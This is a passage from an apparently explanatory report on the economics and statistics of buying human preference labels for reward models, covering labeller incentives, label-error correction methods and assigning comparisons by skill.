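The minimum bonus rises if the labeller can ask a chatbot. Suppose an AI tool picks the right response 80% of the time, and carefully checking its answers raises this to 85%. Care now adds only 5 percentage points, so 0.10 × 0.05 × bonus must be at least $2, and the minimum bonus rises from $57 to $400. The buyer would then pay an average bonus of $34 per comparison to a careful labeller and $32 to one who copied every answer.

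This problem gets worse as the tool improves. In the example, the tool makes mistakes on 20% of comparisons and a careful labeller catches a quarter of those mistakes. The next table keeps that catch rate, the $2 cost of care and the 10% check rate fixed.

| Accuracy without effort | Accuracy with care | Minimum bonus per correct checked answer | Average bonus cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
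| 50% (no tool) | 85% | $57 | $4.86 |
| 80% | 85% | $400 | $34 |
| 95% | 96.25% | $1,600 | $154 |
| 99% | 99.25% | $8,000 | $794 |

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result, building on work by Bastani and Cachon. Suppose the tool's error rate is p and labellers care only about their average pay. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate rules based on accuracy, such as bonuses that depend on a labeller's whole record, may slow this growth but can't prevent the collapse, because the cost still rises without limit as p approaches zero. The proof also covers gold questions, random spot checks and pay for agreeing with other labellers.

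If the tool is 99% accurate and its mistakes are harmless, a buyer might reasonably stop trying to get careful human work and use the tool itself as an AI labeller. But many buyers pay for human labels because they want to catch AI labellers' mistakes. The theory also assumes that people only correct the tool and never change a right answer to a wrong one. If a labeller's own judgement is right 85% of the time and the tool is right 95% of the time, any bonus for accuracy rewards copying the tool, and a larger bonus rewards it more.

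Yin and colleagues propose that the buyer make the tool give a wrong answer on a random share of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks, and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects it. In the running example, if 10% of comparisons are sentinels and a careful labeller catches a quarter of the mistakes, 0.10 × 0.25 × bonus must be at least $2. The bonus must therefore be at least $80, however accurate the tool is on ordinary comparisons. At $80, the buyer pays an average of only $2 per comparison, because a labeller who copies the tool earns no bonus.

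The model leaves out a loophole, however. A comparison has only two possible answers, so someone who always reverses the tool's choice corrects every sentinel without reading anything and earns $8 per comparison. The buyer can close the loophole by adding an equal number of gold questions on which the tool is right and paying $80 for those too. Copying and reversing then both earn $8, while care earns $10 and costs $2, so paying slightly more than $80 makes care the best choice. The average cost rises to about $10 per comparison, and a fifth of the work goes to questions with known answers.

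Sentinels also have to be hard to spot. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the tool's answers or reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past. They argue that a labeller should be able to recognise a sentinel only by checking the answer, especially when the mistake is real. But a labeller could have a second chatbot check the answer, and it would probably catch a crude planted mistake.

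Secret use of chatbots is harder to deal with because the buyer doesn't control the tool. When the retail specialist asked ChatGPT and Copilot for help, the buyer couldn't alter their suggestions. Yin and colleagues say a buyer in this position can add tasks that the AI gets wrong, although this makes the mix of tasks less representative. For preference labels, these would be gold questions on which popular chatbots choose the worse response. Selecting gold questions by a reward model's confidence, as in the Prolific experiment, may instead favour questions that chatbots get right, since comparisons that are obvious to one model are likely to be easy for others. A labeller who pastes everything into a chatbot would then score highly.

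The evidence for sentinels so far comes from calculations that assume labellers' effort follows the theory's formula. In calculations by Yin and colleagues, the full method cut the budget needed for statistical estimates of a given precision by about 80% on a political survey and 70% on a protein dataset. Part of the saving came from choosing which items to label. Nobody has shown that real labellers respond to sentinels as the formula predicts.

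### How the mix of gold questions changes the errors

Gold questions can influence people's answers as well as how much care they take. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.

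Participants looked at images of white blood cells and decided whether each was a blast cell, a sign of cancer. A third of the images were gold questions, and participants saw the correct answer after each of these. Their results on the gold questions decided their place on a leaderboard, with prizes from $30 for first place down to $1 for twelfth. The researchers showed some participants blast cells in 20% of the gold questions and others in 50%, but kept the share at 20% in the remaining images for everyone. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

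When 20% of the gold questions showed blast cells, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blast cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When 50% of the gold questions showed blast cells, misses fell and false alarms rose, so the two error rates were much closer. Pooling several people's answers didn't remove the bias. With the 20% mix and yes-or-no answers, majority votes from groups of nine still missed 28% of blast cells, and an image classifier trained on the groups' labels missed 24%.

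Epping and colleagues attribute this to a cognitive bias, but the prizes also encouraged it. If four in five gold images are healthy, a participant who is unsure scores better by answering "healthy". Doing so also gives more correct answers on the other images, since 20% of those show blast cells too. The balanced mix is better only if missing a blast cell is worse than raising a false alarm, as it usually is in medicine.

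The figures themselves don't apply to preference labels, because when left and right are randomised, neither answer to a comparison is rare the way blast cells are. But the gold questions may be unbalanced in another way. If the longer response is correct in 80% of them, and labellers see the answers, they may learn to choose the longer response whenever they are unsure. The same could happen with refusals or ties. A buyer can easily check the answer key for such patterns. The risk is probably smaller if labellers never see the correct answers, though their pay is then their only feedback.

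### Paying labellers for agreeing with one another

When there is no answer key, a buyer can base each labeller's pay on other labellers' answers, a method economists call peer prediction. The simplest version pays two labellers whenever they choose the same response, but they can exploit this by both always choosing the response on the left.

A better version of paying labellers for agreement subtracts the agreement they would show on unrelated comparisons. The buyer pays two labellers if they match on a shared comparison and deducts the same amount if their answers to two different comparisons match. People who always click left match every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Honest labellers who agree 73% of the time on shared comparisons and 50% on unrelated ones earn 23% of the payment on average. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) generalises this idea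 to labels with more than two options. It proves that no set of strategies earns more than everyone reporting honestly, and that answering without looking earns strictly less.

The proof assumes that each labeller learns from a task only which response seems better. Real labellers can also see which response is longer. If they all choose the longer one, they match on every shared comparison and on about half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 0.50. The scheme would pay them more than twice as much for ignoring quality as for judging it.

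Most of these guarantees also concern the average score. A labeller who gets a fixed bonus for passing a threshold cares about the chance of passing, and honesty could raise the average while lowering that chance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing schemes need strong assumptions to rule this out, and presents one that doesn't need them when labels have two options. Another assumption is that labellers already know that honesty pays. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that people who adjust their answers over time end up reporting honestly in one popular scheme, but only if they learn in certain ways.

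Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, adapt the approach to reward models. Their labellers choose both how hard to work and whether to report honestly. They define three properties that a good payment scheme should have. Judging by their names, one prevents labellers from settling on uninformed answers, one makes honesty a labeller's best response when the others are honest, and one concerns the reward for effort. Their scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, is still a proposal, and they write in the abstract only that they "hope to prove" it has all three properties.

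### What an auction would buy

An auction could show a buyer the lowest pay labellers would accept. In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding their true value, because their bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. A buyer of labels would reverse this, choosing the labeller with the lowest offer and paying the second-lowest offer.

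*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) applies the idea to preference data, but the bidders are language models selling responses, not labellers selling judgements. For each prompt, four models each submit a response and declare its quality. The buyer takes the two responses with the highest declared quality and pays both suppliers according to the lower declared quality of the two. In the basic version, quality means length, so the two longest responses win.

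The usual argument for honest bidding doesn't apply to this rule, because the runner-up's payment depends on its own declaration and it gains by declaring more. If the buyer measures length, suppliers gain by padding their responses. Zhang and Duan assumed honest declarations in their test and used GPT-4's existing scores as the bids. When they trained on a quarter of the data, the auction's pairs produced a better model than ordinary pairs. With all the data, the auction's pairs lost this advantage under ordinary training, and only matched ordinary pairs under a modified method that gives more weight to pairs with a large gap in quality. These results concern which responses to compare, and the test involved no human labellers or real payments.

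Without checks on quality, an auction among human labellers would favour the careless. Someone who plans to click at random saves the $2 that care would cost, so they can offer a lower price than an equally skilled person who plans to read.

### Labellers who want to influence the model

Some labellers work hard and still give false labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that labellers may be strategic or ideologically motivated. They may read both responses closely and then misreport their preference to change how the finished model behaves.

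Suppose five people differ in how much they value short answers, with weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the developer trains a model on the average, which is 1. The person at 3 wants shorter answers than this model gives. By labelling as if their weight were 13, they raise the average to 3 and get what they want. If the developer used the median instead, the result would stay at 1 however much they exaggerated.

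Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that existing RLHF methods are open to this kind of manipulation, and that one strategic labeller can do unlimited damage to the group's welfare. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of labellers. With a team of 40, like the one behind InstructGPT, such a method would then achieve a fortieth of the possible benefit. The worst case is a poor guide to the typical loss, but no method can guarantee both honest labels and a good result in every situation.

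Their own algorithm estimates each person's weights separately, then takes the median weight for each feature of a response. This makes it approximately strategyproof. According to the full proof, labellers can still gain something by exaggerating, because the estimates contain errors and the algorithm chooses cautiously within their margins of error. As the numbers of labellers and labels grow, the result approaches the best possible model, provided the data cover the kinds of response that such a model would give. A developer therefore needs many labels from each person and has to record who gave which label.

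Another remedy is to charge labellers for their influence. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes that each labeller pay for the harm their labels do to the others. If one labeller's labels produce a model that leaves the others $30 worse off in total, that labeller pays $30. Labelling honestly is then the best strategy, whatever the others do. The developer would need to know how much each outcome is worth to each labeller. According to the paper, most RLHF systems impose no such charge.

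Both remedies address labellers who care how the finished model behaves. That probably excludes a contractor comparing two database queries but includes members of the public whose votes decide how a model discusses abortion or immigration. Strategic reporting is therefore a bigger concern when labellers have what Coyne calls authority. Charges would be hardest to defend in that case, because a person with an unusual but honest opinion could be charged for it.

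## How much labelling error reaches the reward model, and can training correct it?

Even with screening, gold questions and bonuses, some wrong labels reach the reward model. Their harm depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern, because the model can average out scattered mistakes but learns consistent ones.

### Random and patterned errors

Random flips mainly increase the number of labels the buyer needs. Suppose careful judges would choose response A with probability ½ + d, where d is small. If a random share ε of the labels flips, the recorded probability is ½ + (1 − 2ε)d. A's lead over ½ shrinks from d to (1 − 2ε)d, while the variance of the labels hardly changes. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so each label provides only (1 − 2ε)² as much information as an error-free one.

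| Labels flipped at random | Information per label | Labels needed to detect a 60–40 preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96 |
| 10% | 64% | 150 |
| 20% | 36% | 267 |
| 30% | 16% | 600 |
| 40% | 4% | 2,400 |

A labelling error rate of 20% requires about 1.8 times as many labels as a rate of 10%. The ratio is higher for lopsided comparisons. Measuring a reward gap of 2.2 with the same precision takes about 2.3 times as many labels at 20% error as at 10%.

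Random error alone seldom justifies a specialist's price. A specialist who costs six times as much as a generalist and has a 10% random error rate is the better buy only when the generalist's random error rate is above about 34%.

Errors that follow a pattern change this calculation. Suppose generalists who judge medical comparisons tend to trust the more confident answer. In 30% of the comparisons the confident answer is wrong, and they choose that answer 70% of the time. In the rest they choose the right answer 90% of the time. Measured against expert judgement, 28% of their labels are wrong. A second workforce also gets 28% wrong, but at random. The buyer collects several labels per comparison and takes the majority vote.

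| Labels per comparison | Majority right, random errors | Majority right, patterned errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 5 | 86% | 74% |
| 25 | 99% | 71% |

With more labels, the patterned workforce levels off at about 70%, because most of its members choose the confident answer even when it is wrong. A reward model can learn the same preference because confident wording is visible in the text, whereas nothing in the text predicts a random flip. The model may learn this preference only for medicine, in which case average accuracy across all subjects would barely show it.

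### Experiments that vary the error rate

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an early experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), which found that raising the error rate in preference labels by ten percentage points can lower a trained model's win rate by tens of points. Later experiments suggest that the damage depends on how close the error rate is to 50% and on who makes the errors.

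*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) trained Flan-T5 models on multiple-choice questions with labels from three simulated labellers. Of its benchmarks, PIQA, a test of physical common sense, is the closest to a preference comparison because each question has two options. These are the results for the largest model, which has 780 million parameters.

| Accuracy of the three labellers | Wrong labels | Model's accuracy after ordinary training |
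|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 77.8% |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | about 37% | 75.1% |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | about 50% | 52.0% |
| 90%, 10%, 10% | about 63% | 26.3% |

With 37% of the labels wrong, the model lost less than three points of accuracy. At 50% it did little better than guessing, and beyond that it learned to choose the wrong option. On a benchmark with four options, accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 61.4% in the worst case, because the wrong labels were spread over three options and the right one remained the most common.

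Averaging is also less effective when a model trains on the same labels repeatedly. On another benchmark, five times as much training lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 42.3% to 40.1%. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute the drop to the model memorising label errors.

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to walk, using a reward model that learned from simulated labellers. With two reliable labellers and three who chose at random, the robot did poorly after 500 to 1,000 comparisons but well after 3,000 to 5,000. When consistently contrary labellers dominated, extra comparisons didn't bring the same improvement. These runs used the team's own correction method, so ordinary training might have done worse.

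Unlike those two experiments, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model for language. The researchers simulated an expert and a non-expert. Both used the human ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, but weighted them differently. The researchers trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on 8,218 of the non-expert's comparisons and tested it on 432 of the expert's.

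Adjusting the non-expert's weights raised agreement between the two labellers by 15.8 points but raised the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2 points. Many of the labels that changed may have been close calls, which have little effect on what the model learns. The test also had only 432 comparisons, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 4 points.

### Errors in the test labels

Developers often test a reward model on labels from the workforce that supplied its training data. The test then measures agreement with those labels, errors included. If the reward model is right with probability a, and a random share ε of the test labels is wrong, its score falls just as a good labeller's does when the answer key contains mistakes:

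measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

If 20% of test labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, because it agrees with the label when both are right (72% of cases) or both are wrong (2%). A perfect model would score 80%. The lead of a 90% model over an 80% model shrinks from ten points to six, so the developer needs a larger test set to tell them apart.

A developer who knows ε can reverse the formula:

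a = (measured accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The estimate of true accuracy is sensitive to ε, the error rate in the test labels. A measured accuracy of 74% implies a true accuracy of 84% if ε is 15%, and 98% if ε is 25%.

Shared errors can mislead the developer in the other direction. A reward model might learn to choose the confident medical answer whenever that answer is wrong, but make no other mistakes. This model would be right 70% of the time. On test labels from the generalists who trust confident answers, it would score 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 84%. A perfect reward model would score only 72% on the same labels, so a developer choosing between the two would pick the biased one.

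Collecting more test labels from the same people makes this worse. The biased model scores 99% against majority votes of 25 generalists, while the perfect one scores 71%. The developer needs test answers from a source without the same bias, such as worked solutions or specialists. At the illustrative $30 a label, 500 specialist judgements cost $15,000 and let the developer measure 90% accuracy to within about 2.6 points, if the specialists are right.

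### How expectation-maximisation works

Without an answer key, a buyer can still estimate who is reliable. Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dawid and Skene applied to this problem in 1979, estimates the right answers and each labeller's accuracy together:

1. Guess the right answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each labeller against the guessed answers.
3. Work out how probable each answer is, giving more weight to labellers with higher scores.
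4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities each time, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose a nurse who is right 95% of the time and two generalists who are each right 65% of the time judge the same large set of medical comparisons. Their mistakes are independent, and the algorithm's only input is their choices.

| Round | Nurse's estimated accuracy | Each generalist's estimated accuracy | Probability that the nurse is right when both generalists disagree with her |
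|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 77% | 35% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% | 45% |
| 3 | 84% | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 84% | 69% | 52% |
| Final | 95% | 65% | 85% |

The algorithm can do this because the nurse agrees with each generalist 63.5% of the time, while the generalists agree with each other only 54.5% of the time. Accuracies of 95%, 65% and 65% explain that pattern best. (So do 5%, 35% and 35%, with every answer reversed, but starting from the majority vote leads to the first solution.)

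In step 3, a labeller with accuracy a gets a weight of log(a/(1 − a)). That is 2.94 for the nurse and 0.62 for each generalist, so her vote outweighs their two votes combined. The final answers are right 95% of the time, compared with 85% for a majority vote.

All this depends on the labellers making mistakes independently. If both generalists trusted confident answers, they would agree with each other more often, and EM could rate them above the nurse. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested what happens when most labellers are usually wrong. They had three simulated labellers answer every question, with accuracies of 90%, 10% and 10%. On one four-option benchmark, a model trained on the EM answers scored 19.4%, below chance, while a model trained on the raw labels scored 44.9%.

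Many datasets also have only one label per comparison, which leaves no agreement between labellers to measure. Cao and colleagues therefore use the model in training as a second opinion. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, and the labeller's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

For a labeller with η = 0.9, w is 97% when the model gives the choice a probability of 80%, and 69% when the model gives it 20%. For a labeller with η = 0.6, the second figure drops to 27%. Training then minimises

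loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

When w is below ½, a label tends to pull the model towards the response the labeller rejected. The labeller's new reliability is the average of w over all their labels.

Cao and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the error-free preferences, but a developer with such a model would hardly need the labels. The estimates also tracked reliability closely in a test with deliberately added errors, though the test used GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. Cao and colleagues warn that the method may assign high confidence to incorrect labels if the starting model is badly wrong.

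### What reliability weighting has gained

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a form of EM closer to Dawid and Skene's. For each labeller, they estimate how often a true win, loss or tie receives each possible label. They then give more weight to comparisons on which reliable labellers agree.

Like Cao and colleagues, they tested their methods on DPO and its variants, which have no separate reward model, so both groups report win rates for finished language models, not reward model error. The win rates in the next table come from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges how often one model's answers beat a reference model's, adjusted for length.

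| Source | Labellers | Task | Ordinary training | With reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 227 real people, from MultiPref | Win rate, Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | The same | Win rate, Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | The same | Win rate, Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | The same | Win rate, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |
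| Ghiasvand and colleagues | Real crowdworkers, the best and worst of a larger group | Accuracy at recognising personal attacks | 84.7% | 92.4% |
| Ghiasvand and colleagues | Real trained raters of similar quality | Accuracy at recognising emotions | 62.1% | 62.5% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Simulated: three reliable, one always contrary | Success rate at a robot sweeping task | near 0% | about 85% |

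The gains on real preference labels are between about one and four points. Some of that gain may come from reducing the influence of contested or implausible labels, which seems to help even when the buyer can't tell the labellers apart. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues used data with no record of individual labellers and treated every label as the work of one person. The win rate still rose by 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. Huang and colleagues had no labeller names for HelpSteer2, so they used each label's position in the record instead, and gained 3.0 points with Llama.

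Dropping close comparisons may also explain part of the gain. The method used by Huang and colleagues leaves ties out of training, and on MultiPref their estimates raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. A simpler filter that removed the labels people had marked as least confident added only half a point to Llama's win rate, against 2.8 points for the full method.

The 7.0-point gain for Mistral also depends on well-chosen settings for each labeller's starting reliability and how fast that estimate is updated. Cao and colleagues report a 35.5% win rate from the best settings they tried on this benchmark, which started every labeller at a reliability of 0.9. Other settings gave win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%, or 1.6 to 4.9 points above ordinary DPO.

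Huang and colleagues also got uneven results. On Arena-Hard, their method raised Llama's score from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered Qwen's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some of their largest gains came where ordinary training had damaged the model. On HelpSteer2, one DPO variant cut Llama's win rate (not adjusted for length) from 31.6% to 12.3%. With their correction, the win rate was 25.6%, still lower than before training.

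Ghiasvand and colleagues used real labels, but for classification rather than preferences. Their method, REALM, treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, and learns how often each labeller guesses. They selected the most and least accurate crowdworkers, so skill varied unusually widely, which helps the method. REALM made almost no difference when the labellers were about equally good. A buyer who has already screened out weak labellers should therefore expect less than the 7.7-point gain REALM achieved on personal attacks.

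Reliability is also hard to estimate when there are only two options. On PIQA, a labeller who is right 90% of the time should score 0.8 under REALM's formula, because half of all random guesses are right, but the estimate was about 0.3. The method still ranked the three labellers usefully and improved the model, but a buyer who used these scores to set pay would badly underpay good labellers.

Hosseini and colleagues use the earlier formula with a β for each labeller, but let β, the labeller's reliability, fall below zero. A negative β reverses the labeller's choices, which makes consistently wrong labels useful. In the walking task, replacing one of three random labellers with a contrary one raised the robot's score after 500 comparisons from 263 to 533.

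The contrary group of labellers can't be identified from the data alone, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The method therefore assumes that the majority is reliable. In simulations, it found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one contrary one, but never with one reliable labeller and three contrary ones.

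These simulations used no human labellers. A person who gave contrary labels on every subject would probably have misread the scale, and a buyer could catch that with a few gold questions.

### Ignoring implausible labels

Ordinary training gives the most influence to labels that contradict the model, so some methods that don't use labellers' identities change the loss. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, a loss with a "redescending" property, meaning that a label's influence falls towards zero as the label becomes more extreme. According to the paper, none of the existing DPO variants it analyses has this property. It also claims that developers can find wrong labels by looking for choices to which the trained model assigns low probability.

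A model may assign a correct label as low a probability as a wrong one. If most labellers believe a medical myth, the label from the one nurse who rejects it will contradict the predictions of a model trained on their labels. Hölder-DPO could then discard the nurse's label, even though it is correct and more useful than the others.

Hölder-DPO raised Mistral's win rate from 28.5% to 30.1% but lowered Llama's from 40.8% to 39.3% in tests by Cao and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method.

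### Finding harmful labels with a trusted set

A developer with a few trusted comparisons doesn't have to rely on the majority or on the model. Min and colleagues use an influence function, which estimates how the reward model's loss on a trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient on the trusted set)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient on the training label)

Each gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the loss fastest. H describes the curvature of the loss over all the training data and adjusts for how strongly that data constrains each parameter. A positive score means the label is harmful, because giving it more weight would raise the loss on the trusted set.

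Calculating this exactly takes too much compute for a large model, so the team approximated H⁻¹ and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took about 11 hours and the influence scores another 92 seconds.

They tested the method by planting errors in Anthropic's public comparisons on helpfulness. In one test, they reversed 6.56% of 15,000 labels to favour longer responses. The trusted set contained comparisons in which the better response was short. A planted error got a higher influence score than an untouched label about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 71% for planted errors that favoured flattery.

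Fifty trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the team took the trusted set from HelpSteer2 instead, the figure fell to 62%. The developer also has to know which pattern to look for, since the team chose the comparisons that exposed length bias for that purpose.

The team then applied the method to the original labels, with nothing planted, and had people check the results.

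| Labels checked | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest influence scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The random sample suggests that about 13% of the labels are wrong by the checkers' standard, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in the full HH-RLHF dataset, which also includes comparisons on harmlessness. The much lower rate in the sample supports the suspicion that many of those flags were false alarms.

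Automatically reversing the 100 highest-scoring labels would correct 47 errors but introduce 38 new ones. Using the scores to choose which labels a specialist reviews would be better. At $30 a judgement, reviewing these 100 labels costs about $64 for each error found, compared with about $231 for a random sample.

### What correction after purchase can't do

A single reliability score per labeller hides differences between subjects. In the invented skill table, the nurse is right 86% of the time in medicine and 65% in code, while the programmer is right 63% and 90% of the time. If both judge equal numbers of comparisons in the two subjects, their overall scores are 75.5% and 76.5%. When they disagree on a medical comparison, the programmer is slightly more likely to be right based on the overall scores, but the nurse has a 78% chance of being right based on the medical scores.

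REALM can learn a separate score for each labeller in each subject. In one simulation, each of three labellers was right 90% of the time in one subject and 10% in the other two. The largest model scored 61.4% with these estimates, 54.9% with ordinary training and 64.8% with correct labels. The subject of each question was known in advance. Ordinary training ignored who gave each label, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from scoring labellers separately in each subject.

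Real datasets may be too small to score each person separately in each category. MultiPref has 41,844 labels from 227 people, or about 184 each. Split over ten categories, that leaves about 18 labels per person per category, too few for a precise score even if the right answers were known. Huang and colleagues gave each person only one overall score and still found unstable estimates for people with few labels.

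Weighting also can't supply knowledge that the labellers lack. If they all prefer the same wrong answer about a drug interaction, any set of positive weights will favour that answer. RE-PO can overrule a label if the model gives the recorded choice a low enough probability, but the correction comes from what the model had already learned. For a labeller with a reliability of 0.9, that probability must be below 10% before w falls under ½.

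The buyer also pays for the labels that weighting discards. At the earlier illustrative prices, $500,000 buys 72,000 usable generalist labels. If a third of them come from people who are guessing, the buyer has spent about $167,000 on labels that perfect weighting would ignore. Choosing a suitable labeller before buying each label could avoid much of that expense.

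## How can comparisons be assigned by skill and category?

To choose labellers before buying, a developer needs a skill table, a budget, and each labeller's price and capacity. The assignment problem is to decide how many comparisons in each category go to each labeller so that as few labels as possible are wrong. Let x_ic be the number of comparisons in category c that labeller i judges, and a_ic that labeller's accuracy in the category. The developer wants to

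minimise Σ x_ic (1 − a_ic)

within these limits:

- The x_ic in each category add up to the number of comparisons in it.
- No labeller gets more comparisons than they have time to judge.
- The total cost, Σ p_i x_ic, stays within the budget, where p_i is labeller i's price.

Everything here is a simple sum, so standard linear-programming software can solve even large cases quickly.

### Relative skill

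Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons about code and 100 about history, and two labellers who can each judge 100. Ana is right 90% of the time in code and 75% in history. Ben is right 65% of the time in code and 72% in history.

| Assignment | Correct code labels | Correct history labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges 50 of each | 77.5 | 73.5 | 75.5% |
| Ana judges code, Ben history | 90 | 72 | 81% |
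| Ana judges history, Ben code | 65 | 75 | 70% |

The best plan gives Ana no history comparisons, even though she is better at history than Ben. She leads him by 25 points in code but only 3 in history, so she helps more by judging code. Economists call this comparative advantage. The plan costs no more than an even split because each person still judges 100 comparisons.

A developer can account for prices in a similar way. Suppose Ana charges $30 a label, and the developer could hire more people like Ben at $5. Using Ana for code costs $25 more per comparison and adds 0.25 correct labels on average, or $100 for each additional correct label. In history, the same $25 adds only 0.03 correct labels, or about $833 each. A developer who would pay $200 for an additional correct label should use Ana for code and Ben for history, even if Ana has hours to spare.

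### One specialist or several generalists

Instead of hiring a specialist, a developer can ask several generalists and take the majority vote. If the generalists make mistakes independently, the choice between these options depends mainly on how accurate the generalists are.

| Labels bought for one comparison | Cost | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seven generalists, each 70% accurate | $35 | 87% |
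| Nine generalists, each 70% accurate | $45 | 90% |
| One specialist, 90% accurate | $30 | 90% |
| Three generalists, each 80% accurate | $15 | 90% |
| One specialist, 85% accurate | $30 | 85% |

Seven generalists who are each 70% accurate cost more than the 90% accurate specialist and are together right less often. Three generalists who are each 80% accurate are together right more often than the 85% accurate specialist, at half the price.

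Shared errors can reverse the second result. Suppose a common misconception affects 20% of the comparisons, and each generalist is right 30% of the time on those and 92.5% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is now right only 83% of the time, and a majority of seven 82%. The 85% specialist is then more accurate, provided they don't share the misconception. A buyer can't detect this problem from a skill table, because it lists each person's accuracy but not whether people make the same mistakes.

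For training data, voting may also be a poor use of generalists. On the information measure used earlier for random flips, an error-free label counts as 1 and a label that is right 70% of the time counts as 0.16. Seven such labels on seven different comparisons add up to 1.12, while a majority vote of seven on one comparison counts as 0.56. Training the reward model can average out the errors across similar comparisons. Votes are more useful for gold questions and test sets, where each answer has to be right.

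### What a real buyer has to add

Real prompts don't arrive sorted into code and history, but a developer can have a language model sort them. The model will make some mistakes, but even mediocre sorting is good enough for assignment to help. If 10% of each category is missorted, Ana and Ben's share of correct labels drops from 81% to 79.9%. Each further 10% lowers the share by another 1.1 points, until at 50% the result is the same as an even split.

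Deciding how narrow to make the categories is harder. "Code" covers both database queries and computer graphics, and few programmers judge both equally well. But each new category adds a column to the skill table, and the buyer needs enough gold questions to fill that column.

Some prompts belong to several categories. For example, a parent might ask for a spreadsheet formula that works out a child's dose of paracetamol. A programmer can tell whether the formula works, and a nurse can tell whether the dose is safe, but the table has no column for people who can do both. A developer that sees many such prompts can make the combination its own category. If it sees only a few, it can split the judgement between two people.

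The buyer also has to know which labeller made each choice. Some managed labelling companies return only the choices, as Scale AI did for OpenAI in 2019. A fixed account number for each labeller is enough to build a skill table without names, but the buyer also needs the right to direct work to particular accounts. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can still compare whole vendors, or a vendor's specialist and generalist teams, and give each one a row in the table. It could also leave assignment to the vendor and pay according to accuracy in each category, because a vendor paid a flat price per label has little reason to save its best programmers for code.

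Labellers also come and go. *Online Assignment of Heterogeneous Tasks in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2015) studies a version of the problem in which workers arrive one at a time and name a price for each task they can do. The buyer has a fixed budget and must hire or refuse each worker immediately. The aim is to complete as many tasks as possible, so a developer who cares about accuracy would have to change the objective.

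### Learning skills while buying

A new buyer has no skill table. It could ask labellers what they are good at, but *Learning to Match* (2017) warns that workers may not rate their own skills truthfully. *Learning to Hire Teams* (2015) notes that most marketplaces for expert work track each worker's reputation by skill, which gives a buyer a better starting point.

Testing everyone first is expensive, but a rough test is often enough to choose an assignment. Suppose a buyer gives Ana and Ben 20 gold questions each in code and another 20 each in history. The four scores will be imprecise, but the buyer only needs to know whether Ana's lead over Ben is larger in code than in history. The buyer will get this wrong about 12% of the time. Choosing by these scores gives 79.7% correct labels on average, compared with 75.5% for an even split. The test takes 80 gold judgements, which is too many for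 an order of 200 comparisons but a small cost for an order of 20,000.

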